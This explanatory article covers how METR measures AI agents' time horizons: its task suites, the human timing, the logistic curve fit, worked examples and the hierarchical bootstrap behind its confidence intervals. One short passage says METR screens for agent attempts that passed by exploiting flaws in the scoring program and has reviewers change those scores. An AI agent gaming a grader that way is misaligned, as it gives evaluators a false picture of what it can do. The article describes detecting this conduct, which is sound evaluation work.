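# METR's time horizons: how the logistic curve is fitted and how uncertain the result is

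## What does METR measure before any curve is fitted?

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability in units of human working time. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since published values for more than thirty AI systems. METR tests agents. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it run commands, edit files and otherwise act on a task. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time, where "length" means the time a skilled person needs. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

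GPT-4's 50% horizon, for instance, is about 4 minutes. This means roughly that GPT-4 has an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person 4 minutes, such as looking up a fact on Google (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Newer agents have horizons of several hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon of the leading agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

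METR estimates time horizons from a table in which each row records one attempt by one agent on one task. The row lists the agent, the task, whether the attempt passed, and how long the task takes a person. Errors in these entries can make the fitted curve less accurate.

### The tasks

METR's January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), has 228 tasks from three collections. The tasks take humans from about one second to just under 30 hours.

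Sixty-six of the tasks are SWAA tasks (Software Atomic Actions), single steps that take a person less than a minute. METR wrote these because its other tasks take a person around a minute or more, which makes them too hard for measuring systems like GPT-2 and GPT-3. Many are multiple choice. One is to pick which of four files, including "credentials.txt" and "main.py", is most likely to have a password in it. Others involve filling in a missing word of code or doing a bit of arithmetic.

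Another 157 tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. An HCAST task consists of written instructions, usually some starting files, and a program that scores the result. The last 5 come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, each expected to take an expert about eight hours. One of the original RE-Bench problems is to write a graphics-processor program that computes running totals over a huge list of numbers as fast as possible.

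Kwa and colleagues give these examples from the original suite:

| Human time | Task | What it involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | find_shell_script | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | wikipedia_research | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | oxdna_simple | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | munge_data | Work out a conversion rule from example files and write a script that applies it |
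| 8 hours | cuda_backtesting | Rewrite a trading backtest for a graphics processor, aiming at a 30-fold speed-up |

SWAA tasks mostly take between 2 and 15 seconds, and HCAST tasks mostly take more than 4 minutes. Few tasks fall in between, so Kwa and colleagues warn that they can't measure horizons in that gap precisely.

METR also groups similar tasks into families, and TH1.1 has 79 of them. For example, making a 3x3 crossword and making a 5x5 crossword are in the same family. Families range in size from one task to about 20. An agent that can make one crossword can probably make another, so twenty tasks from one family provide less information than twenty unrelated tasks. METR accounts for this both when fitting the curve and when computing its uncertainty.

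In all the tasks, unlike in much ordinary work, a program checks whether the result is good enough, nobody else competes or collaborates, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors and found that, among tasks that take humans equally long, agents did worse on the messier ones. A horizon therefore describes performance on fairly tidy technical work.

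### How a task gets its human time

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. They have about five years of experience on average and work in the same computing environment as the agents. METR records their screens to prevent cheating and pays bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. For the original suite, METR used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number at about four per task.

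METR used a different set-up for SWAA because its usual one adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, too much to accurately time a two-second task. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks in a custom web application that stops the clock when they choose an answer.

Only successful attempts count towards a task's human time, and METR averages their times with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people finish a task in 20, 60 and 180 minutes, the ordinary mean is about 87 minutes, because the slow attempt dominates the sum. The geometric mean is the cube root of 20 × 60 × 180, which is 60 minutes. It treats "three times faster" and "three times slower" as deviations of equal size. This suits the data, because Kwa and colleagues found that human times for a task spread out roughly evenly in ratios. They also found that the geometric mean predicts the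 agents' success better than the ordinary mean does. In a January 2026 note for METR on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa estimated that ordinary averages would come out about 25 percent higher.

Leaving out the failures is more debatable. METR argues that people often fail for reasons that don't apply to an agent: they lack the particular expertise, get bored, or give up early because the payment scheme makes moving on to another task more profitable. But if some people fail because the task is long or hard, the remaining successes are the fast ones, and the human time is underestimated. Kwa and colleagues accept this, and they trust the times of the longer tasks least, since often fewer than half of the human attempts on those tasks succeed.

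By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29 percent of the TH1.1 tasks have no usable human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate. The expert can base this on how long similar tasks took, or on how long a staff member needed when testing the task under looser conditions. In the original, smaller suite, only 21 tasks, about one in eight, relied on such estimates. Most of the longest tasks now do. For RE-Bench, METR instead assigns every task eight hours, the time limit that the human participants had.

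METR measures how long a task takes a capable person who has never seen the project before. Kwa and colleagues tested a few real programming issues from one of METR's own code repositories, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents succeeded on these issues about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would. So a "two-hour task" in METR's sense is closer to two hours for a new hire or a freelancer than to two hours for someone who knows the system. The measured time also includes reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer, which took between a quarter and three quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes in the recordings that METR's staff annotated.

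### How an agent gets its results

An agent receives the same instructions as the human participants and works alone until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or the amount of text it can process. Since the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, METR repeats each task. Kwa and colleagues typically made eight attempts per agent and task. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it now typically makes six, and a full evaluation takes about 1,000 attempts.

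METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail. For many tasks this is automatic, because the answer is right or wrong. Other tasks produce a score on a continuous scale, so METR sets a threshold. On HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the human participants were trying to reach. RE-Bench had no target score, as its participants had eight hours to do as well as they could, so METR uses the average score of the people who worked for between 7 and 9 hours. If that average is 0.60, an agent's attempt that scores 0.61 passes, while attempts that score 0.59 and zero both fail. This loses information, but it gives every task the same kind of result.

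Before counting the results, METR also looks for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Software and staff flag suspicious attempts, and several reviewers decide whether to change their scores.

### Logarithms, odds and the logistic curve

The human times in the suite differ by a factor of roughly 100,000, so on an ordinary scale all the tasks under an hour would be bunched together at one end. METR therefore uses the logarithm of human time, which counts doublings. Eight minutes is three doublings of one minute, so its value in base 2 is 3. Going from 4 to 8 minutes is one step, and so is going from 4 to 8 hours. The scale also suits the results, because Kwa and colleagues found that the average success rate on each task, over all agents, fell steadily as the logarithm of its human time rose. The R² was about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect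 fit.

Success rates also need a change of scale, because a straight line through percentages would eventually predict rates above 100 percent or below zero. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a success rate of 80 percent means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, about 1.39 in this example. A 50 percent success rate has log-odds of 0, and a 20 percent rate has log-odds of about −1.39. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit.

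The logistic curve is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds $x$ back into a probability:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

METR assumes that an agent's log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the time a human needs for a task doubles. For example, an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, whose log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling, has log-odds of −0.6 on two-hour tasks, which the logistic curve converts to a success rate of 35%. Its success rate is 23% on four-hour tasks and 65% on half-hour tasks.

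METR reports each horizon with a 95% confidence interval, which estimates how much the horizon might have differed with another draw of tasks and attempts. For OpenAI's o3, METR published a 50% horizon of 121 minutes when it released TH1.1, with an interval from 74 to 201 minutes. METR calculates the interval by recomputing the horizon many times on randomly redrawn versions of its data and keeping the middle 95% of the results.

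### What a 50% horizon does not mean

The two hours in an agent's two-hour horizon describe how difficult a task is, measured by how long it takes a person. The most common misreading is that the agent can work unattended for two hours. The table doesn't include the time an agent takes. METR reports on its results page that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in several rounds.

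The 50% in a two-hour time horizon is an average over tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it cannot, so the agent doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance on each two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon it at the time estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt on around a third of the tasks, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

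Kwa also cautions that some work is worth handing over to a model only if it succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, and a 50% horizon does not imply that success rate for tasks of any length, however short. Horizons also vary by subject area, according to Kwa's note. When METR applied the same method to operating a computer by sight, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

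### The versions

A published horizon also depends on the version of the method used. TH1, the original suite of March 2025, had 170 tasks: 97 from HCAST, 7 from RE-Bench and the 66 SWAA tasks. For TH1.1, in January 2026, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53, changing the human time for 26 of them. Most of the removed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. METR also moved its evaluations from Vivaria, its own software for running agents, to Inspect, a widely used alternative from the UK AI Security Institute. It recalculated the horizons of 14 agents, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. Some still changed considerably, with GPT-5 rising from 138 to 214 minutes and one version of GPT-4 falling from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

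On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the term that pulls the slopes of the fitted curves towards zero. Horizons published as TH1.1 before that date can therefore differ from those published after it, even though the task suite is the same.

By then the suite had few tasks left that the best agents could not do, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes it as nearly saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

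## How is the curve fitted, and how are the 50 and 80 percent horizons read from it?

METR fits each agent a curve with two adjustable numbers, a horizon and a slope. Kwa and colleagues write it as

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the agent passes a task, $t$ is the task's human time, $h$ is the agent's horizon, $\beta$ is the agent's slope, and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. METR knows $t$ in advance and estimates $h$ and $\beta$ from the agent's results. When $t = h$, the two logarithms cancel and the prediction is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so $h$ is the 50% horizon.

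The equation is easier to interpret in terms of odds. A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the same curve can also take this form:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

With a slope of 1, the odds of success are the horizon divided by the human time. An agent with a one-hour horizon has odds of 4 to 1 (80 percent) on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 (20 percent) on a four-hour task. A larger slope makes the success rate fall faster as tasks get longer. With a slope of zero, human time would make no difference and there would be no horizon.

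On some benchmarks, task length barely affects difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same approach to other benchmarks, including Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, using video length in place of human time. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7 percent of the questions on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a 50 percent horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because accuracy falls so slowly with length. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the AI systems, doubling the length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

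The equation also has no term for guessing, so predicted success approaches zero on very hard tasks. On the multiple-choice SWAA tasks, an agent has a 25 percent chance of guessing correctly. Kwa and colleagues say this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### Choosing the horizon and the slope

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of three tasks, and passes eight times on a 15-minute task, five times on a one-hour task and twice on a four-hour task. A curve with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 1 predicts exactly these success rates. But if the agent passes five times on the four-hour task instead of twice, no curve of this shape goes through all three points, so METR needs a rule for choosing the closest fit.

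The rule is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a post from March 2026, METR gives the quantity that the fit makes as large as possible. For one agent it is

$$\sum_{i} w_i \big[\, S_i \log p_i + (1 - S_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\big]$$

The sum runs over the tasks. $S_i$ is the share of attempts the agent passed on task $i$, $p_i$ is the success rate the curve predicts for that task, and $w_i$ is the task's weight. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the best curve has the total closest to zero.

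Take the four-hour task, where the agent passed half its attempts and the original curve predicts 20 percent. With a weight of 1, its term is

$$0.5 \times \log 0.2 + 0.5 \times \log 0.8 = -0.805 - 0.112 = -0.916$$

A prediction of 50 percent would raise this term to its maximum, −0.693, but raising the curve at four hours also changes its predictions for the other two tasks. If all three tasks have equal weight, the best total is −1.92, compared with −2.11 for the original curve. The curve that achieves this has a horizon of 152 minutes and a slope of 0.47. It predicts success rates of 75, 61 and 45 percent on the three tasks, compared with the agent's actual rates of 80, 50 and 50 percent. One task can move the horizon this far only because there are just three tasks.

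METR fits each agent separately, using only that agent's results, so adding a new agent does not change the earlier horizons. Because $S_i$ is a share, a task the agent attempted eight times counts no more in this formula than one it attempted six times.

### How much each task counts

The weight of a task is one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A task alone in its family has a weight of 1. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of $1/\sqrt{16}$, or a quarter, so the whole family has a weight of 4.

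Without weights, this family would count 16 times as much as the single task. That would be right if its tasks were no more alike than any others in the suite. If they were copies of one another, the family should count only once, so each task would need a weight of one sixteenth. The square root is a compromise between the two.

In the example above, giving the four-hour task a weight of a quarter would lower the horizon from 152 minutes to 95. The weights also limit the influence of the 66 SWAA tasks. These tasks belong to only five families, so their total weight is at most about 18.

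METR found that dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10 percent. In March 2026, METR corrected a penalty on steep slopes that had made all the curves slightly too shallow.

### From the curve to a horizon

With $h$ and $\beta$ known, METR can calculate the human time at which the agent should succeed at any given rate $p$. Solving the odds equation for $t$ gives

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

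For $p = 0.5$, the bracket is 1, so the 50% horizon is $h$. For $p = 0.8$, the bracket is $1/4$, so the 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. The 50% horizon is $4^{1/\beta}$ times as long as the 80% horizon, and this ratio depends only on the slope $\beta$.

| Slope | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the 50% horizon is 4 hours | Predicted success on a task twice as long as the 50% horizon |
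| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 16.0 | 15 min | 41% |
| 0.6 | 10.1 | 24 min | 40% |
| 0.8 | 5.7 | 42 min | 36% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 1 h | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 h 35 min | 26% |

The 80% horizon is very sensitive to the slope. When the slope drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the 80% horizon falls by almost half, although predicted success on a task twice as long as the 50% horizon changes by only about 3 percentage points. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1.

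The curve has only two parameters, and they determine both the 50% and 80% horizons. METR (2026) points out in Kwa's January note that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent has improved on hard tasks. In the three-task example, when the agent passed the four-hour task twice in ten attempts, its 50% horizon was 60 minutes and its 80% horizon was 15 minutes. When it passed five times, with the other results unchanged, its 50% horizon rose to 152 minutes and its 80% horizon fell to 8 minutes. The better result on the long task made the curve shallower, so it dropped below 80% at a shorter task length.

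The formula also gives a 99 percent horizon, which at a slope of 1 is 1/99 of the 50 percent horizon, but METR does not publish one. According to Kwa's note, measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of them faulty. If faulty tasks held every agent's success rate to 98 percent on even the shortest tasks, every agent's estimated 99 percent horizon would be zero.

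The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50 percent, which may differ from where the agent's observed success rates cross it. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon METR put at about an hour. The agent failed all tasks of two to four hours, a range for which the post counts only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests. These failures pulled the whole curve down, so that it ran below the 95% confidence intervals of the observed success rates for tasks of 30 to 60 minutes and of one to two hours.

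An agent can sometimes complete tasks longer than its horizon. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes in the original study, but it passed several tasks that take people more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes METR's values, at one point wrongly describes the horizon as the length of the longest task an agent can do, although its methodology section defines it correctly.

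### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.5

On the original suite, TH1, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, as the technology news site The Decoder reported. These two numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole curve. The 50% horizon is 289 minutes, so the ratio is 289/27, or about 10.7. Setting $4^{1/\beta}$ equal to this ratio and solving for the slope gives

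$$\beta = \frac{\log 4}{\log 10.7} = \frac{1.386}{2.371} \approx 0.585$$

The odds equation then predicts the success rate for a task of any length. An eight-hour task takes 480 minutes, and 289/480 is 0.602. Raising this to the power 0.585 gives odds of 0.743, which is a success rate of 0.743/1.743, or 43 percent. The table lists more predictions, next to those for an imaginary agent with the same 50% horizon and a slope of 1.

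| Human time | Claude Opus 4.5, slope 0.585 | Same 50% horizon, slope 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 96.5% | 99.7% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 91% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 71% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 38% |
| 30 hours | 26% | 14% |

The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 is very shallow. It predicts that the agent will fail about one in 28 attempts at one-minute tasks and pass about a quarter of its attempts at 30-hour tasks, which are about as long as the longest in the suite. The predicted success rate falls by only 17 percentage points between 8-hour and 30-hour tasks. METR fitted this curve with the penalty still included, and the slope would have been slightly steeper without it.

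### Base-2 logarithms and METR's code

METR publishes its analysis code, and the code writes the curve differently from the paper. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* lists what it produced for 14 AI agents from the original study. The code uses the base-2 logarithm of human time in minutes, and instead of $h$ and $\beta$ it fits an intercept $a$ and a coefficient $b$:

$$\text{log-odds} = a + b \log_2 t$$

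The intercept $a$ is the agent's log-odds of success on a one-minute task, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The coefficient $b$ is negative and gives the change in log-odds each time the time a human needs doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, $t = 2^{-a/b}$ minutes. For OpenAI's o1, the intercept is 2.70 and the coefficient is −0.51, so the horizon is $2^{2.70/0.51}$, or 39 minutes, which is the value Kwa and colleagues report.

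Dropping the minus sign and dividing by the natural log of 2 (0.693) converts a coefficient per doubling into a slope per natural-log unit. The table shows the results for some of the rows in Hilton's list. The last two columns follow from his rounded values.

| | Intercept | Coefficient per doubling | Slope $\beta$ | 50% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
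| GPT-2 | −2.29 | −0.49 | 0.71 | 2 seconds | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 1.36 | −0.56 | 0.81 | 5 minutes | 5.6 |
| o1 | 2.70 | −0.51 | 0.74 | 39 minutes | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.13 | −0.70 | 1.01 | 60 minutes | 3.9 |
| Human participants | 2.55 | −0.39 | 0.56 | 93 minutes | 11.8 |

Confusing a slope per doubling of task length with a slope per natural-log unit leads to large errors. METR's comparison of domains gives the average slope on the original suite as roughly 0.6 per doubling. This is about 0.87 per natural-log unit, and it makes the 50% horizon about 5 times the 80% horizon. Misreading the 0.6 as a slope per natural-log unit would give a ratio of 10 and halve every 80% horizon. Many benchmarks in that study publish only one overall score per AI system, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a slope, so METR assumed the average slope and solved for the horizon.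 When it tested this shortcut on its own suite, the results were usually within 25 percent of the horizons from the full fit.

The code also fits a curve to the human participants, including their failed attempts. Their horizon is about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think the payment scheme makes this figure artificially low. The human slope of 0.56 is also shallower than that of any AI agent in Hilton's list. Claude Opus 4.5 is close, at about 0.585, and a commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes this as evidence that Claude has basically caught up with the human slope.

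The code still contains the penalty. METR kept it for convenience when correcting the mistake, but made it too weak to have any practical effect.

Hilton proposes a simple explanation for why the slopes are close to 1. He treats a task as being as hard as its hardest part, and longer tasks have more parts, so they are more likely to include a very hard one. In his model, the task and the agent each get random numbers drawn from the same range, with more numbers for longer tasks and more capable agents. The agent succeeds if it has the highest number. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so if the agent gets 60 numbers and the task gets 120, the odds of success are 60 to 120, or 1 to 2. If the number of draws for a task is proportional to its human time, this is exactly METR's equation with a slope of 1. Hilton acknowledges that real agents can also fail on an easier part of a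 task, which his explanation leaves out.

### Comparison with item response theory

METR adapted its curve from item response theory, the statistical methods behind many standardised exams. A common version, the two-parameter logistic model, predicts the probability that a person answers a question correctly:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta_{\text{question}}\,(\eta_{\text{person}} - \alpha_{\text{question}})\big)$$

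Here $\eta$ is the student's ability and $\alpha$ is the question's difficulty. The fit estimates both from the students' answers, so a question that even strong students get wrong gets a high $\alpha$. The slope $\beta$ describes how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker students.

Kwa and colleagues changed the standard model in two ways. They set each task's difficulty to the logarithm of its human time instead of estimating the difficulty, so an agent's ability becomes the logarithm of its 50% horizon. They also gave each agent, rather than each question, its own slope.

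The first change lets METR express ability in minutes and hours. A standard item response model estimates ability on an abstract scale, which METR would have to convert into times. Its estimates for one agent would also depend on how the other agents did, because it uses all their results to estimate the tasks' difficulties. METR's version also has only 24 parameters for the 170 tasks of the original suite and 12 agents, compared with about 350 in the standard model.

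Because METR's curve uses human time as the measure of difficulty, it predicts the same success rate for all tasks with the same human time, even if agents find some of them much harder. Kwa and colleagues mention two tasks, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", that were among the hardest for agents in their ranges of length. Both involve working out a hidden function when every test of it has a cost. An item response model would estimate the difficulty of these tasks from the agents' failures. METR's fit keeps them at their human times, so the failures lower the curve instead. METR also gives up some of item response theory's tools for designing tests, such as Fisher information, which measures how much a question reveals about ability.

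The second change gives each agent, rather than each question, its own slope, so the curves of two agents can cross. When each question has its own slope, a person with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of success on every question. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 has almost five times the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its curve is much shallower. For one-minute tasks, the fitted curves predict 98.4 percent success for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 96.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 has higher predicted success only on tasks longer than about 7 minutes.

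## How does the hierarchical bootstrap produce the confidence intervals?

METR calculates its confidence intervals with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that makes new datasets by redrawing from the original one. It uses this method because it can't write thousands of new task suites to see how much an agent's horizon would vary between them.

Suppose an agent attempts 20 unrelated tasks once each and passes 12, a success rate of 60 percent. Bootstrapping this rate means drawing 20 results at random from the original 20, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some results will appear two or three times and others not at all, so the new success rate might be 55 or 70 percent. Over thousands of such redraws, the middle 95 percent of the success rates run from 40 to 80 percent, and that range is the 95% confidence interval. Redrawing from the old results imitates drawing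 new tasks, because the old results are the best available evidence of how the agent would do on new ones.

This simple version assumes that the results are unrelated. METR's results come in groups, since attempts belong to tasks and tasks belong to families, so METR redraws them in groups too.

### The three levels

METR bootstraps each agent separately. For TH1.1 the procedure is:

1. Draw 79 families at random from the suite's 79 families, putting each one back before the next draw. On average, 37 percent of the families don't come up at all, and others come up two or more times.
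2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way, as many as the family contains.
3. Within each drawn task, draw attempts in the same way, as many as the agent made.
4. Recompute the task weights for the new sample.
5. Fit the logistic curve again and record the 50% and 80% horizons. One such redrawn dataset, with its fit, is a replicate.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 many times, sort the recorded horizons, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

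Kwa and colleagues use 10,000 replicates, so 250 horizons lie below the interval and 250 above it. With that many replicates, random variation in the resampling barely changes the interval. The lower end, meant to be the 2.5th percentile, might really be the 2.2nd or the 2.8th.

An early version of METR's code left out step 4. This bug was one of the real programming issues that METR used to compare its own staff with contractors and agents. A maintainer of the code fixed it in 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on a fix that still needed changes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 made five attempts each, and every attempt scored zero. METR confirmed in its March 2026 post that the bootstrap now recomputes the weights for each sample.

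### One replicate, worked through

Imagine a suite with only three families of two tasks each, and an agent that makes four attempts at every task.

| Family | Human time | Attempts passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crosswords | 30 min | 4 of 4 |
| Crosswords | 2 h | 3 of 4 |
| Data cleaning | 15 min | 4 of 4 |
| Data cleaning | 1 h | 2 of 4 |
| Hidden functions | 1 h | 1 of 4 |
| Hidden functions | 4 h | 0 of 4 |

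The logistic curve that best fits these results has a 50% horizon of 79 minutes and an 80% horizon of 38 minutes.

The bootstrap draws three families with replacement. In this example, it draws crosswords twice and data cleaning once. Crosswords, which the agent is good at, now count double, and the hidden functions, which it mostly failed, are left out. Refitting the curve at this point, with the two copies of crosswords treated as separate families, gives a 50% horizon of 190 minutes. Treating them as one family of four tasks would lower their weights and give 174 minutes.

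The next step draws two tasks within each of the three families. Suppose the first copy of the crossword family gets the two-hour task twice, while the other copy and the data cleaning family keep both of their tasks. The last step draws four attempts for each task. The two-hour crossword has three passes and a fail to draw from, and its three copies end up with 2, 3 and 3 passes out of 4. The one-hour data cleaning task goes from 2 passes to 3. The two shorter tasks can't change, because the agent passed every attempt at them. The final fit has a 50% horizon of 166 minutes and an 80% horizon of 78 minutes, and these two numbers go into the sorted lists.

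In this example, the draw of families raised the 50% horizon from 79 to 190 minutes, and the draws of tasks and attempts then lowered it to 166. Three families allow only 27 possible draws at the first step, so we can list them all. The horizons below come from refitting the curve after the family draw, before any tasks or attempts are redrawn.

| Families drawn | Number of the 27 draws | 50% horizon |
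| --- | --- | --- |
| Each family once | 6 | 79 min |
| Crosswords twice, data cleaning once | 3 | 190 min |
| Crosswords once, data cleaning twice | 3 | 114 min |
| Crosswords twice, hidden functions once | 3 | 113 min |
| Crosswords once, hidden functions twice | 3 | 64 min |
| Crosswords three times | 1 | 120 min |
| No crosswords | 8 | 60 min |

In the last two rows, the fit has no best slope. Without the crosswords, the agent has no failures on tasks shorter than an hour and no passes on longer ones, so making the curve steeper always improves the fit. The 50% horizon still settles at one hour, but so does the 80% horizon, which is clearly wrong. In METR's code, the very weak penalty that remains would keep the slope finite.

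A replicate can also produce an almost flat curve. If an agent's fitted success rate on one-minute tasks is 60 percent and the slope is 0.02, the formula gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,200 years. Kwa and colleagues don't mention discarding any replicates. A few such values have little effect on the interval, because percentiles depend only on the order of the horizons, so a horizon of 1,200 years counts the same as any other above the 97.5th percentile. The upper end of the interval becomes meaningless only if more than 2.5 percent of the replicates are like this. Such replicates should be rare with 79 families and an agent that passes most short tasks and fails most long ones.

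### Why attempts on the same task are not independent

Nguyen and Fithian checked how often an agent's attempts at a task all had the same result. If the fitted curves were right and the attempts were independent, this would happen for about 60 percent of agent-task pairs. It happened for 83 percent.

The mismatch is larger near an agent's horizon. If six attempts at a task were independent and each had a 50 percent chance of success, all six would have the same outcome only 1 time in 32. According to METR's results page, GPT-5's attempts all had the same outcome on around two-thirds of the tasks close to its horizon.

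This happens because tasks with the same human time differ in difficulty for the agent. A pass on the first attempt suggests that the task is one of the easier ones, so a pass on the second is more likely. Nguyen and Fithian's own model gives each task a difficulty and adds a separate correlation between attempts, because an agent may do unusually well or badly on a particular task given its general ability and the task's general difficulty. As a result, their fit gives each attempt less weight when an agent has made many at the same task.

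METR's bootstrap handles the problem by resampling tasks before attempts, so when a task drops out of a replicate, all its attempts drop out with it. Step 3, which redraws the attempts, has no effect on the 83 percent of agent-task pairs where every attempt had the same result.

### Why more families help and more attempts don't

GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon show how much the choice of tasks and the luck of each attempt contribute to the uncertainty. GPT-5 always passes a third of these tasks, always fails a third and has mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on the mixed tasks is 50 percent, its success probabilities are 1, 0 and 0.5 in equal shares, which have a variance of 1/6. The luck of a single attempt adds 1/12 on average, all from the mixed tasks.

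Some of the differences between tasks are shared by whole families. Nobody has published the share for this case, so suppose it is half. The variance then splits into three equal parts of 1/12, for families, tasks and attempts. With $G$ families of $m$ tasks each, and $r$ attempts per task, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{1}{12\,G}\left(1 + \frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{m r}\right)$$

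TH1.1 has about three tasks per family and METR now makes about six attempts per task, so the bracket is $1 + 0.333 + 0.056 = 1.389$. The interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance.

| Change | Bracket | Effect on the interval's width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as many attempts per task | 1.361 | 1% narrower |
| Twice as many tasks in each family | 1.194 | 7% narrower |
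| Twice as many families | 1.389, but $G$ doubles | 29% narrower |

Even unlimited attempts would narrow the interval by only 2 percent. The guess about families has little effect on this result. If tasks in the same family were no more alike than any others, doubling the attempts would still narrow the interval by only 2 percent. Treating every attempt as independent would make the interval about a third as wide as it should be.

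An error in the success rate causes a larger error in the horizon when the fitted curve is flatter. If all success rates near the horizon were 5 percentage points too high, the estimated horizon would be about 22 percent too long for an agent with a slope of 1 and about 40 percent too long for one with a slope of 0.6.

METR has some direct evidence that variation between attempts has little effect on the estimated horizon. When it moved to new software for running agents, it ran three agents on the new task suite under both the old and new software, using the same tasks but new attempts. METR reports that GPT-4o's horizon went from 6 minutes to 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 56 to 57 and o3's from 116 to 119. The confidence interval for o3 runs from 73 to 201 minutes, so almost all of its width must come from the choice of tasks.

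The prediction about families is harder to check. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, counts 50 families in TH1 and 79 in TH1.1. That increase should make the intervals about 20 percent narrower on a logarithmic scale. The interval for GPT-5 hardly changed, but the one for Claude Opus 4.5 became about 40 percent narrower. METR also doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, which affect the strongest agents most.

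### What the interval covers

The interval indicates how much an agent's horizon would vary if METR replaced the whole suite with a new draw of similar tasks. To make this precise, Nguyen and Fithian imagine a large population of tasks from which METR drew its suite, and define an agent's true 50% horizon as the human time at which its average success rate over that population is 50%.

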